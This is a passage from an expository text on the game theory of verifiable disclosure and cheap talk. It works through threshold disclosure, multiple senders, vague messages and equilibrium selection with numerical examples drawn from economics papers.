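In Milgrom's game the receiver had no choice but to read every message at its worst. Here she has some latitude. For an unused message m to stay unused, no sender who could send it may gain from it. A sender with signal s already gets the larger of s − c and η, and m would bring him b(m) − c. So b(m) can be no higher than the larger of s and η + c, for every s in m. The sender with the lowest signal in m sets the tightest limit:

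b(m) ≤ the larger of min m and η + c.

The cutoff is η + c. If all of m lies above it, the receiver must read m as its lowest signal, as before. If m includes signals below the cutoff, she may hold any belief up to the cutoff that m allows. The table compares two of the examples, one with an uncertain sender (p = 3/4, no cost, cutoff 1/3) and one with a cost of 0.10 (p = 1, cutoff 0.20).

| Message that nobody uses | Beliefs allowed with an uncertain sender | Beliefs allowed with a disclosure cost |
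|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.6" | 0.6 only | 0.6 only |
| "At least 0.25" | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.25 only |
| "At least 0.1" | 0.1 to 0.33 | 0.1 to 0.20 |
| "Between 0.1 and 0.15" | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.15 |
| "Between 0 and 1" | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.20 |

The last row covers a sender who proves only that he has a signal. A fully skeptical receiver would assume that his signal is the lowest possible. But when the sender may not have a signal, she could also treat this message like silence, and no sender would behave differently. A sender who hides a signal of 0.05 already gets 1/3 by saying nothing, so he would gain nothing by sending a message that also gets him 1/3.

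The same latitude eases the problem of sets without a lowest member. In Milgrom's game, no equilibrium exists if the sender can report "above 0.2". With an uncertain sender, that report is harmless because the receiver can read it as 0.3. "Above 0.5" is still a problem, since whatever value above 0.5 the receiver infers, a sender with a slightly lower signal would want to make the report. Closed sets are therefore necessary only above the cutoff. A worst possible signal isn't necessary either, which is why Smith can find a cutoff for normally distributed values, which have no lower limit.

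A sender whose signal is above the cutoff can still send a vague message in which the lowest value is his own signal, as in Milgrom's game. Verrecchia gives the example of a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 per share and claims that they will be at least $1.

If a vague statement escapes the penalty for hiding information, the proof holds as it stands with c negative. If regulators treat a half-truth as concealment, vague messages cost more than exact ones, so a sender would use one only if it led the receiver to a belief strictly above his own signal. That can't be true of every sender who uses the message, because the receiver's belief is the average of their signals. The proof breaks down when vague messages cost less than exact ones, because the costs in step 1 no longer cancel and a sender may accept a belief below his own signal in return for the lower cost.

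### Several senders

Now suppose several senders report to the same receiver. Kartik and colleagues assume that the senders' signals are independent, conditional on whether a fact is true. The uniform example fits this model if the fact is true with probability one half and signals near 1 are more common when it is true.

Under independence, the receiver can process the messages one at a time, updating her belief after each. Each message multiplies her odds by some factor. If she starts from even odds, a disclosed signal of 1/3 halves them, and so does silence when she expects a cutoff of 1/3. If two such senders are both silent, her odds fall to 1 to 4, so she assigns the fact probability 1/5.

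The other sender's possible silence gives a sender with signal 1/3 no reason to behave differently. He halves the odds whether he discloses or stays silent, and the other sender's message then multiplies the same number. More generally, a higher interim belief, meaning the belief based on one sender's message alone, leads to a higher final belief whatever the others send. Each sender therefore still wants his own message to produce the highest interim belief. Without message costs, his cutoff is the same as if he were the only sender, for any payoff that rises strictly with the receiver's belief.

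Allowing vague messages does not change the threshold. If the receiver treats a set of signals as the lowest signal in it, the interim belief is no higher than after exact disclosure, so the equilibrium with exact messages survives. Conversely, a sender who chooses a vague message must get an interim belief at least as high as his own signal, and the averaging argument then shows that the message reveals his signal. Message costs don't affect this argument because they are the same for vague and exact messages.

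When disclosing or hiding has a cost, adding a second sender changes the cutoffs. This follows from the theorem that gives Kartik and colleagues' paper its title: when two people start from different beliefs, each expects further evidence to move the other's belief, on average, towards his own. For example, the sender with a disclosure cost of 0.10 has a cutoff of 0.44. At the cutoff, he knows that the right belief is 0.44, but the receiver believes 0.34 if he is silent. He expects a second sender's message to raise her belief to about 0.36, which makes silence better than disclosure, so he discloses less. With a penalty for hiding, the receiver's belief after silence is too high from his point of view. He expects the second sender to lower it, so he discloses more.

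With p = 3/4 for each sender and uniform signals, the cutoffs are roughly:

| Message cost | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for disclosing | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 for hiding a signal | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Kartik and colleagues conclude that a second sender always helps the receiver if disclosure is free or hiding is costly. If disclosure is costly, she may be worse off with two senders than with one, even when the senders want opposite things.

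Independence matters for these results. Two senders who share a signal and want the same thing behave like one sender who is more likely to be informed. In the uniform example without costs, the probability that at least one has the signal is 15/16, and the cutoff falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If the senders want opposite things, Kartik and colleagues show that each discloses strictly less than they would alone.

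### What each step assumes

The proof uses different assumptions at different points, so an exception to one of them may leave the rest standing.

| Step | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The old outcome survives | Every set above the cutoff has a lowest signal. A vague message costs at least as much as exact disclosure. Every sender likes a higher belief, whatever his signal. |
| A sender who proves something gets at least s − c | Every sender with a signal can prove it exactly, and this costs him no more than a vague message would. |
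| Senders who share a vague message have the same signal | A strictly higher belief is strictly better for the sender, and the receiver knows this. She updates by Bayes' rule. Only senders with a signal can send the message. |
| Each informed sender gets the larger of s − c and η | Silence is free and open to everyone. |
| The silence belief solves the same equation as before | Senders without a signal cannot prove it, and the receiver cannot tell silent senders apart. |
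| The result extends to several senders | Given the truth, the senders' signals are independent. |

The assumption about silent senders is stronger than it looks, because a sender who can prove nothing can still talk. One manager may say that the results are not in yet and another may say that everything is going well, but the proof so far treats both as silent.

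## Cheap talk: why it has no influence here, and when it does

Remarks such as "the results are not in yet" and "everything is going well" are cheap talk, so any manager can make them. Let b(w) be the receiver's belief when a sender says w and shows no evidence, where w can also be silence. Proof costs c, as before.

1. Any sender can say any w, whatever his signal, and so can a sender without a signal.

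2. A sender who shows no evidence gets b(w), and he strictly prefers a higher belief. If some senders used words that led to a belief of 0.3 while others used words that led to 0.4, the first group would switch.

3. All the words in use therefore lead to the same belief, η. Words that nobody uses cannot lead to a higher one, or somebody would use them.

4. A sender with signal s then chooses between s − c and η, just as he did when his only alternative to proof was silence. Since the receiver's belief is η after every phrase in use, η is also the right average for everyone who shows no evidence. This is the silence belief of the simple game, so t − c = η(t) gives the same cutoffs.

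The old outcomes also remain equilibrium outcomes, because if the receiver responds to every phrase as she would to silence, no sender has a reason to prefer one phrase to another.

This is why Kartik and colleagues can say that cheap talk would not affect their results. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, proves the second step for a sender who has no evidence and wants the highest possible action from the receiver. If two messages led to different actions, nobody would send the one that led to the lower action.

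In the uniform example with p = 3/4 and no costs, suppose the receiver believes any sender who says "I have no data." Her estimate is then 1/2, so every sender with a signal below 1/2 says it too. Once she accounts for this, her estimate falls, as it did with silence, until it reaches 1/3. A sender who truly has no data can't distinguish himself from those hiding low signals, because they can repeat anything he says.

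Cheap talk can still give the receiver information without changing her belief about the fact in question. Suppose senders who hide signals between 1/6 and 1/3 say "no comment", along with a quarter of those who have no signal, and everyone else who discloses nothing says "I have no data". The probability that the sender has no signal is one third after "no comment" and 60% after "I have no data". The receiver therefore learns something about who is hiding evidence, but her belief about the fact is 1/3 in both cases, so no sender prefers one phrase to the other.

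Words added to exact disclosure don't change the buyer's belief, because the evidence already leaves only one possible signal. If a seller proves that the signal is 0.6 and calls it outstanding, the buyer still believes it is 0.6. With vague evidence, each combination of evidence and words counts as a separate message, and the earlier averaging proof applies to each one.

### One number, and everyone wants it higher

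The argument assumes that the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's belief only through a single number, and that every sender strictly prefers that number to be higher. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, the fact is either true or false, so the receiver's belief is a single probability. The argument also assumes that talking lowers every sender's payoff by the same amount, if at all. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) contains a similar no-influence result for groups in conflict, where every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Talk becomes partly informative again if it lowers some types' payoffs more than others', however small the difference.

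When there are more than two possible states, one number no longer describes the receiver's whole belief. In Smith's example, a firm's value is uniform on [0,1]. Firms with values in the middle say "coffee" and the rest say "tea". If the middle runs from 1/4 to 3/4, the receiver's estimate is 1/2 after either word, but she is much less certain after "tea".

This matters if the receiver also does something that depends on her uncertainty. For example, an analyst might publish an estimate of the firm's value with a margin of error. If the firm cares only about the estimate, "tea" and "coffee" can lead her to publish different margins. If the firm also wants a narrow margin, perhaps because investors pay less for risky shares, every firm will say "coffee" to get one, and the word will lose its meaning.

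The mean and variance of a belief can also offset each other. Smith describes a model by Gigler (1994) in which a firm sells shares to raise money, and its expected profit rises with both the mean and the variance of demand. Investors may then pay the same price after two messages that lead them to different estimates of demand, because the message that leads to the lower estimate also leaves them more uncertain.

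In all these cases, every message the sender uses must give him the same payoff. If his payoff always rises with a single number that summarizes the receiver's belief, all those messages must lead to the same number, so his choice of words has no influence on it. If his payoff depends on the belief in a more complicated way, different beliefs may give him the same payoff, so his words may influence what the receiver believes.

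### A degree and a few words

*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives an example in which evidence and cheap talk together achieve what neither achieves alone. A worker applies to a firm that can hire him for finance, hire him for accounting or reject him. The worker may be a financial analyst, an accountant or unskilled. The table gives the worker's payoff first and the firm's second.

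| Worker | Finance job | Accounting job | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 2, 1 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Accountant | 2, −2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Unskilled | 2, −2 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Every worker prefers finance to accounting and accounting to rejection. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one, so it will hire a worker for a job only if it is at least two-thirds sure the worker suits the job. Half of all applicants are unskilled, a quarter are analysts and a quarter are accountants. Analysts and accountants have a degree, which proves they are skilled but doesn't show in which trade.

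Suppose a skilled worker shows his degree and says nothing. The firm gives each trade probability one half. Its expected payoff from hiring him for either job is −0.5, so it rejects him.

Now suppose workers have no degrees and can only talk. Every worker can say anything, so they must all get the same payoff. If that payoff were above zero, the firm would have to hire at least sometimes after every message workers use, which requires being at least two-thirds sure of the worker's trade each time. At most a third of applicants could then be unskilled, but half of them are, so the firm rejects everyone. Wu notes that talk alone could get workers hired if no more than a third were unskilled.

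When workers can both show a degree and say which job they want, there is an equilibrium in which the analyst shows his degree and asks for finance, while the accountant shows his degree and tosses a coin to decide which job to ask for. A worker with a degree who asks for accounting must be an accountant, so the firm hires him and he gets 1. A worker with a degree who asks for finance is an analyst with probability 2/3, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting him. It hires him half the time, so asking for finance also gives an expected payoff of 1, and the accountant is willing to toss the coin. An unskilled worker has no degree, and the firm rejects him whatever he asks for.

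Five in eight skilled workers get a job this way, though one in eight is an accountant working in finance. If all accountants told the truth, the firm would always hire a worker with a degree who asked for finance, so accountants would start asking for it too. Because accountants occasionally lie, asking for finance is worth no more than asking for accounting, which keeps both requests believable.

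The outcome is still wasteful, because matching every skilled worker to his own trade would raise the skilled workers' average payoff from 1 to 1.5 and the firm's from 1/8 to 1/2. According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), this kind of waste is typical of cheap talk when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on what he knows. Under its assumptions, an outcome is efficient only if the sender is certain to get his favourite action.

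Wu's example has other equilibria. Suppose the analyst asks for finance two-thirds of the time and the accountant asks for accounting two-thirds of the time. After either request, the firm is exactly two-thirds sure of the applicant's trade, and it may hire as rarely as it likes, provided that both requests give the applicant the same payoff. These equilibria can give skilled workers any payoff from 0 to 1. When that payoff is 0, the firm learns something about each applicant's trade but still rejects everyone.

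Evidence clearly helps the worker here, since he gets nothing from words alone, but it doesn't always help the sender. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that, depending on the players' preferences, every equilibrium with verifiable messages may be better for the sender than every cheap-talk equilibrium, or every one may be worse.

Words matter in Wu's example because a skilled worker's payoff does not rise steadily with any one belief. As the firm becomes more confident that he is an analyst, his payoff goes from 1 to 0 and then to 2. The coarseness of the degree alone does not explain why words matter. If the firm cared only about a general level of skill and paid more for a higher level, workers who showed the same degree would all choose the words that raised the firm's estimate most, and those words would again be uninformative.

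### When the accountant has his own certificate

Wu then gives the accountant a certificate that proves his trade. He can get 1 by showing it, so he gets at least 1 in every equilibrium. This also helps the analyst, as long as he shows his degree. If asking for finance with a degree paid less than 1, no accountant would do it. The firm would then know it was dealing with an analyst, hire him and pay him 2. If asking for finance paid more than 1, every accountant would do it, and the firm could no longer be two-thirds sure of meeting an analyst. So analysts and accountants both get exactly 1.

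Wu states this as the only possible payoff for both, but there is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the analyst doesn't show his degree. If the firm never expects to see a degree, it may believe that someone who shows one is equally likely to be an analyst or an accountant, and reject him. The accountant shows his certificate and gets 1, while the analyst gets 0, like the unskilled.

If the analyst could prove his trade too, he would always do so and get a payoff of 2. Accountants could not imitate him, so the firm would learn everything it needed without anyone tossing a coin.

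### Evidence divides, words blur

Wu's general theorem covers any finite number of states, any receiver, and a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. The sender must also be able to combine the pieces of evidence he has. In any equilibrium, the states fall into separate parts, and three conditions hold:

- Within a part, the sender gets the same payoff whatever his state and whichever message he sends.
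- This payoff is at least what he could guarantee himself by showing evidence, even if the receiver responded to it in the way he liked least.
- He cannot do better by sending a message from another part.

Conversely, any outcome that meets these conditions is an equilibrium outcome if the receiver always responds optimally. In the labour market, unskilled workers form one part and skilled workers the other. Evidence separates the parts, and within each part the sender and receiver play a cheap-talk game.

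The third condition rules out some arrangements that look plausible. In another version of the example, the three types are equally likely, and the firm would hire for finance if it knew only that the worker was skilled. Analysts and accountants would both like to pool and get a payoff of 2. But they have different kinds of evidence, so the only message both can send proves nothing. Unskilled workers can send it too, so the pool cannot be sustained.

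Threshold disclosure has the same structure, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the range of signals is continuous. In the uniform example, senders with no signal and senders with signals below 1/3 form one part, where everyone gets 1/3. Each signal above 1/3 forms its own part. Talk within the first part has no influence because everyone in it wants the same number to be higher.

Wu also proves that full disclosure remains the only outcome when the sender can prove any true statement and always wants a higher action, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility from that action. The sender in this model can add any words he likes to his evidence and choose his messages at random, so the result extends Milgrom's theorem to a salesman who can also use cheap talk.

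The condition of equal payoffs within a part comes from *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), which studies senders who have no evidence and whose preferences do not depend on what they know. A set of beliefs can arise in equilibrium if the beliefs average to the receiver's initial belief and her best responses can give the sender the same payoff at each of them.

In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. The think tank's payoffs are 1, 2 and 0 respectively. Only one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure it is good. In equilibrium, the think tank always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good, and does so a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 therefore leaves the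 lawmaker exactly three-quarters sure, and he passes it half the time. Either recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1. Skilled workers in Wu's labour market are in the same position, with a threshold of two-thirds instead of three-quarters.

Lipnowski and Ravid show how to find the best payoff a sender can get from cheap talk. Each way of informing the receiver has a message that gives the sender his lowest payoff. If that payoff is at least what he gets when she learns nothing, he can get it in some equilibrium, even if he would not stick to that way of informing her. Telling the truth would give the think tank a payoff of 1 or 2, so it can get 1. It cannot get more, because no way of informing the lawmaker raises his confidence in reform 2 after every message. If the think tank could commit in advance to a rule for its recommendations, it could average 5/3.

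They also show that, with three or more states, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns something from cheap talk, though it may not change what she does.

### Several things to talk about

Talk can also have influence when the receiver needs to estimate more than one thing. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) gives the example of a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first, so its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the audience's estimates.

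Let the two levels of seriousness be independent and uniform on [0,1]. If the network reported which scandal was worse, naming the first would produce estimates of 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second, and a payoff of 3. Naming the second would give only 2, so the network would always name the first. Suppose instead that each possible pair of levels is a point in a square, and the network reports which side of a line through the centre the true point is on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides and their payoffs, so at some angle in between the payoffs must be equal.

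Here, the network reports that the second scandal is the big story if its seriousness exceeds about 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the first. The estimates for the first and second scandals are then 0.44 and 0.74. Otherwise it plays up the first scandal, and the estimates are 0.56 and 0.26. The network's payoff is 2.5 either way, because playing up the first scandal, its favourite, raises that estimate by only 0.12 and lowers the other by 0.48.

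Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, with at least two dimensions, an influential equilibrium of this kind exists for any continuous payoff that depends only on the estimates, whatever the receiver's initial beliefs. With one dimension, the line becomes a single point that separates good news from bad. A sender who always wants a higher estimate would report good news wherever the point was.

Cheap talk can influence a buyer who may walk away when the seller has two products. Suppose the products' qualities are uniform on [0,1], and so is the value of the buyer's alternative, which only she knows. If the seller says nothing, she expects 1/2 from each product and buys with probability 1/2. If he tells her which is better, she expects 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to lie, since naming either product gives the same probability of a sale.

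Cheap talk can change the disclosure threshold. Suppose the seller has evidence about both products with probability 3/4, must show all of it or none, and can show it for free. If he can't talk, he discloses when his better product exceeds a cutoff t that solves 1/2 − t = 1.5t³, which is about 0.40. Now suppose sellers who show nothing can recommend a product. Those with evidence name their better one, and those without name one at random. The cutoff then solves 1/2 − t = t³, which is about 0.42. Recommendations make showing nothing slightly more valuable, so sellers disclose a little less. The old cutoff remains an equilibrium because the buyer can ignore recommendations, but it is no longer the only one.

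### Receivers who know something too

If the receiver has information of her own, the sender may not know how she will respond to a message. Seidmann (1990), in *Effective cheap talk with conflicting interests*, showed that cheap talk can then influence her even if all sender types rank her actions in the same way, because different types may expect different responses to the same message.

For example, suppose a shop has one guitar, which suits either beginners or experts. The buyer knows which she is, and the seller only wants a sale. After paying, she has a net gain of 1 if the guitar suits her and a net loss of 3 if it doesn't. Shops tend to attract the customers they stock for, so 70% of the buyers who come to see a beginner's guitar are beginners, and likewise for experts. Without advice, a beginner is only 70% sure that the guitar suits her, so she doesn't buy. If she believes what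 the seller says about the guitar, she buys if he says it suits her type. A seller with a beginner's guitar then makes a sale 70% of the time by telling the truth and 30% of the time by lying, so he strictly prefers the truth.

The receiver's private information isn't enough by itself to give cheap talk influence. If it is another independent signal about the same true-or-false fact, a higher belief after the sender's message still leads to a higher final belief, whatever the receiver knows, as it did with several senders. So all senders choose the same words as before. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) shows that in other settings the receiver's private information can benefit a sender who relies on talk, but that some equilibria no longer hold.

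The guitar seller strictly prefers to tell the truth, whereas Wu's accountant is indifferent and happens to lie half the time. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, argues that equilibria based on such indifference are fragile. Suppose some workers like the finance job slightly more than other workers do, for reasons unrelated to their trade. Those who like it more will ask for finance and the rest for accounting, whatever their training. The firm then learns nothing about a worker's trade from the requests, and it rejects everyone. Barton finds that small private differences of this kind generally make persuasion by talk impossible when the sender's preferences are unrelated to what he knows. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) recounts a similar finding by Diehl and Kuzmics about equilibria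 like the news network's.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh are more optimistic, but they consider more limited doubts about the sender. They show that cheap talk can still influence the receiver if the sender knows about more dimensions than he has possible biases, or if there is only a small chance that his bias differs from the expected one. Under Barton's assumptions, almost every sender has a slightly different bias, and hardly any are exactly indifferent. The guitar seller could also have a slightly different bias and would still tell the truth, because he would lose more than half his sales by lying.

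## When a better belief does not always pay the sender more

The uniqueness proofs for full and threshold disclosure rely on the assumption that a worse opinion always lowers the seller's payoff, but often it doesn't.

### One unit at a fixed price

Suppose a product's quality is uniform on [0,1], everyone knows that the seller knows it, and the price is 0.6. The buyer takes one unit if she expects a quality of at least 0.6, and otherwise she buys nothing. The seller cares only about making the sale. (Grossman's monopolist also sells a single item, but he sets the price, so a better opinion always earns him more.)

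In the simple message space, a seller whose quality is at least 0.6 can prove it and make the sale. A seller who stays silent never makes the sale. If silence sometimes led to a sale, every seller would choose a message that sometimes does. The buyer would then expect a quality of at least 0.6 after every message in use, which is impossible because quality averages only 0.5. So the sale happens with probability 0.4 in every equilibrium.

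In the rich message space, every seller with a quality of 0.2 or more can print "at least 0.2". Their qualities average 0.6, so the buyer buys, and the sale happens with probability 0.8. Sellers below 0.2 cannot truthfully print the label, and the buyer takes every other vague label to mean the lowest quality it allows. A seller with quality 0.9 could prove it but would gain nothing, because the buyer already buys. Grossman's argument, in which the best sellers separate themselves one by one, therefore does not apply.

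Full disclosure is still an equilibrium with the new messages, as Kartik and colleagues say, because the buyer may instead expect nobody to print "at least 0.2" and would then read it as 0.2. But it is no longer the only equilibrium. There are also equilibria with pools that start anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so the sale can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Their own results still hold because their senders always gain from a higher belief.

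The extra sales make the buyer worse off. With full disclosure, she buys only products worth 0.6 to 1 and gains 0.08 on average. When all sellers with products worth at least 0.2 pool, her gains on the better products exactly offset her losses on the worse ones.

The threshold disclosure result also fails. If the seller has evidence only with probability 3/4, the probability of a sale is 0.3 in the simple message space and can be as high as 0.6 in the rich one. A seller without evidence never makes a sale.

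### What commitment would add

Even if the seller could commit to a disclosure rule before learning the quality, he could not sell more than 80% of the time, because the products the buyer takes must have an average quality of at least 0.6, and the best 80% average exactly that. Vague messages therefore let him sell as often as commitment would.

Titova and Zhang, in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, prove that some equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff whenever the receiver has two actions, the sender always prefers the same one, and what he knows varies continuously. They also describe the equilibria for any finite number of actions. Take an outcome that assigns one action to each thing the sender might know. It can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

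- The sender always does at least as well as he would by proving everything.
- The receiver is willing to take each action when all she knows is that the sender's case is one of those assigned to it.

In the equilibrium, each sender names the set of cases that share his action, and the receiver reads every other message skeptically. Skeptical reading therefore supports pooling just as well as it supports full disclosure.

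The result for two actions can fail when the sender's information isn't continuous. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor knows whether a defendant is guilty, which has probability 0.3, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By committing to a rule for his messages, the prosecutor could win convictions 60% of the time, with the judge convicting every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Without commitment, he would want to send the convicting message in every innocent case, and guilt would then be too unlikely for the judge to convict. In equilibrium she convicts only the guilty, 30% of the time.

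The seller's pool works because the line at 0.2 separates products that differ, whereas the prosecutor would have to separate identical cases. Titova and Zhang show that with two actions, the gap becomes negligible when there are many possible cases and each is unlikely.

### More than two choices

When the receiver has more than two actions, the sender may earn less than his commitment payoff even if his information is continuous. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is uniform on [0,1]. The buyer chooses the product if she expects quality of at least 1/2, and the bundle if she expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and less from the product alone.

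Suppose the seller earns 0.5 from selling the product alone. Full disclosure gives him an average profit of 0.375. He can raise this to 0.5 if sellers with quality between 5/16 and 11/16 disclose only that range and sell the product, while sellers above 11/16 disclose only that and sell the bundle. The sellers above 11/16 have an average quality of 27/32, but the buyer requires only 3/4 for the bundle. Sellers from 1/4 to 5/16 can therefore join them, which lowers the average to exactly 3/4. All of them print "between 1/4 and 5/16, or at least 11/16". This raises the average profit to 0.5625, the most he could earn with commitment.

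Oddly, a seller with quality 0.3 now sells the bundle and a seller with quality 0.5 sells only the product. The better seller can't use the label that sells the bundle, because it would be false on his product.

If the product alone earns 0.6, a seller who could commit would widen the group that sells it, up to a quality of about 0.83. In the disclosure game, the best sellers would leave that group, since a seller with quality 0.8, for example, can prove its quality and sell the bundle instead. In the seller's best equilibrium, the group stops at 3/4.

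| Profit on the product alone | Full disclosure | Seller's best equilibrium | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |

In this example, the seller gains from commitment only if the product alone earns more than about 0.55. Shishkin and colleagues consider a more general setting, in which the receiver chooses among finitely many actions based only on the quality she expects. They prove that full disclosure gives the sender his lowest equilibrium payoff, that another equilibrium gives him strictly more, and that every payoff in between also arises in equilibrium.

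If his product comes in whole units, even Milgrom's salesman does not always earn more when the buyer expects higher quality. In the earlier example, a buyer who expects quality v wants v² units at a price of 1. If she can buy only whole units, she takes four at any expected quality between about 1.87 and 2.12. A salesman with quality 2.1 therefore earns the same if she believes his quality is 1.9.

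Proof can also hurt a sender when it is too easy to use. Suppose an expert earns 1 if a voter passes a bill, 0.9 if she passes an amended version, and nothing if she passes neither. The bill's merit is uniform on [0,1]. The voter wants the amended version if she expects a merit of at least 0.5, and the original if she expects at least 0.8. The expert's best equilibrium gives him about 0.772. Now suppose the voter wants the original at 0.75 instead. The expert's best equilibrium payoff falls to about 0.759, although she has moved towards the outcome he likes most. When he knows that the merit is between 0.75 and 0.8, he now proves it to get the original bill. The group of cases in which she passes the amended version no longer includes these high-merit cases, so it can include fewer low-merit ones and still average 0.5. Shishkin and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the expert's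 best equilibrium gives him less than his commitment payoff.

### Buyers who would rather not be known

In the games above, some senders gain from exact proof, but other senders never do. Suppose a buyer knows how much a product is worth to her, and the seller, who has no costs, names a take-it-or-leave-it price. The buyer is now the sender and the seller the receiver. If she proves that her value is 0.7, he charges 0.7 and she gains nothing. A skeptical seller who reads "between 0.2 and 0.7" also charges 0.7, because the worst case here is the highest number, as it was on the fat label.

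Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1]. If she can only disclose her value exactly or stay silent, she gains at most 0.125 on average. This is because the price for silent buyers must be at least 1/2. Every buyer who values the product above that price stays silent, so the seller would earn more by raising any lower price to 1/2.

Vague messages help the buyer. If buyers above 1/2 say "at least 1/2" and the others say "at most 1/2", the seller charges the first group 1/2 and the second 1/4, and the buyer's average gain is 0.156. Buyers can keep dividing the lower group in half, so that those who say they are between 1/4 and 1/2 pay 1/4, those who say they are between 1/8 and 1/4 pay 1/8, and so on. Everyone then buys, and the average gain rises to 0.167. A buyer with a value of 0.9 cannot claim to be in a cheaper group, and if she sent any other message, the seller would charge her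 at least 0.9.

| What buyers say | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0 | 0.500 |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| "At least 1/2" or "at most 1/2" | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| Repeated halves | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| The most any information could give the buyer | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, prove that equilibria can come arbitrarily close to the last row. They show that for every pair of average payoffs the buyer and seller could get if someone gave the seller information about the buyer, under any rule, the disclosure game has an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to that pair. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris had already worked out which pairs are possible in the pricing example. The buyer gets at least 0, the seller gets at least the 0.25 he would earn without information, and together they get at most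 0.5.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose an information rule divides buyers into finitely many groups, with practically no buyer in more than one. Each buyer can name her group, and the seller charges the price he finds best for it. After any other label he assumes the highest value, so a buyer who departs from the arrangement gains nothing. She can't be worse off inside her group, because a buyer can always refuse to buy.

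2. Other information rules send identical buyers to different groups. If values vary continuously, one can cut their range into tiny slivers and deal the slivers out to the groups in the right proportions. The seller faces nearly the same mix of buyers as before, and the continuity conditions in the theorem ensure that payoffs hardly change.

The second step fails if a single value has a large probability, for the same reason that the prosecutor's rule failed. Suppose the buyer's value is 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. An outside designer could group all the low-value buyers with half of the high-value ones. The seller would be willing to charge this group a price of 1, and the high-value buyers in it would gain. In the disclosure game, the other high-value buyers would join the group and the seller would raise the price to 2, so the buyer's equilibrium payoff is zero.

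The theorem requires that the sender never strictly gain from revealing everything, whereas Milgrom's salesman can. Each message must also have a worst type, as in the earlier games. Skepticism still deters the sender from using unexpected messages, but it no longer gives her a reason to disclose everything, because doing so is no better for her than being taken for the worst type.

Cheap talk alone would not help the buyer in the pricing example, because all buyers want the lowest price. Ali and colleagues point out that adding cheap talk to evidence would leave the set of equilibrium payoffs almost unchanged, because that set already includes nearly every possible payoff.

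They also apply the theorem to insurance. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests, partly out of concern that customers who are allowed to disclose their results would end up having to. Under the theorem, that outcome is possible, but so is one in which customers do almost as well as under the information rule that is best for them. The ban's effect on customers therefore depends on which equilibrium the market would reach without it.

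### Which equilibrium to expect

Economists often narrow down equilibria by asking whether some senders would want to explain an unexpected message. Joseph Farrell's test for cheap talk, neologism-proofness, rejects an equilibrium if a group of senders could say "this message comes from us" and exactly that group would gain from being believed. *Verifiable disclosure* (Cianciaruso and Bertomeu, 2017) develops a common framework for disclosure games, including those with costs and those with uncertainty about the sender's evidence, and adapts this kind of test to it.

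The test can favor silence. In the earlier example, where the product is good with probability 0.8 and proof costs 0.5, there is one equilibrium with proof and one with silence. Suppose sellers in the equilibrium with proof ask buyers to value silence at 0.8, as buyers do in the other equilibrium. Good sellers would gain, since they keep only 0.5 after paying for proof, and bad sellers would gain too. Both would therefore be silent, which makes 0.8 the correct value. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) generalizes this result to a market with several equilibria. Only the equilibrium with the highest price for silence, and so the least disclosure, can pass the test.

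*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) begins with an election in which skepticism looks arbitrary. A centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing leader would suit the times, each with probability one half. He can prove which it is or say nothing, and he cares only about winning. The voter's payoff is 1 from electing a challenger who suits the times, 0 from electing one who doesn't, and 0.9 from reelecting the incumbent.

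If the incumbent is silent whatever he knows, the voter learns nothing and reelects him. But in another equilibrium, she treats silence as near-proof that the times call for the right, and elects the right-wing challenger whenever she hears nothing. The incumbent then loses whatever he does, so he may as well reveal the truth. This lopsided reading of silence raises the voter's payoff from 0.9 to 1.

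Milgrom's buyer has a better reason to be suspicious, because if she read silence more kindly, the seller with the worst product would stay silent too. In the election, an incumbent who knows that the times call for the left has the same reasons for silence as one who knows that they call for the right. Gieczewski and Titova imagine him announcing that he would prefer to reveal nothing in either case, so the voter can learn nothing about the state from his silence. The announcement is true, and he benefits in both cases if the voter believes it.

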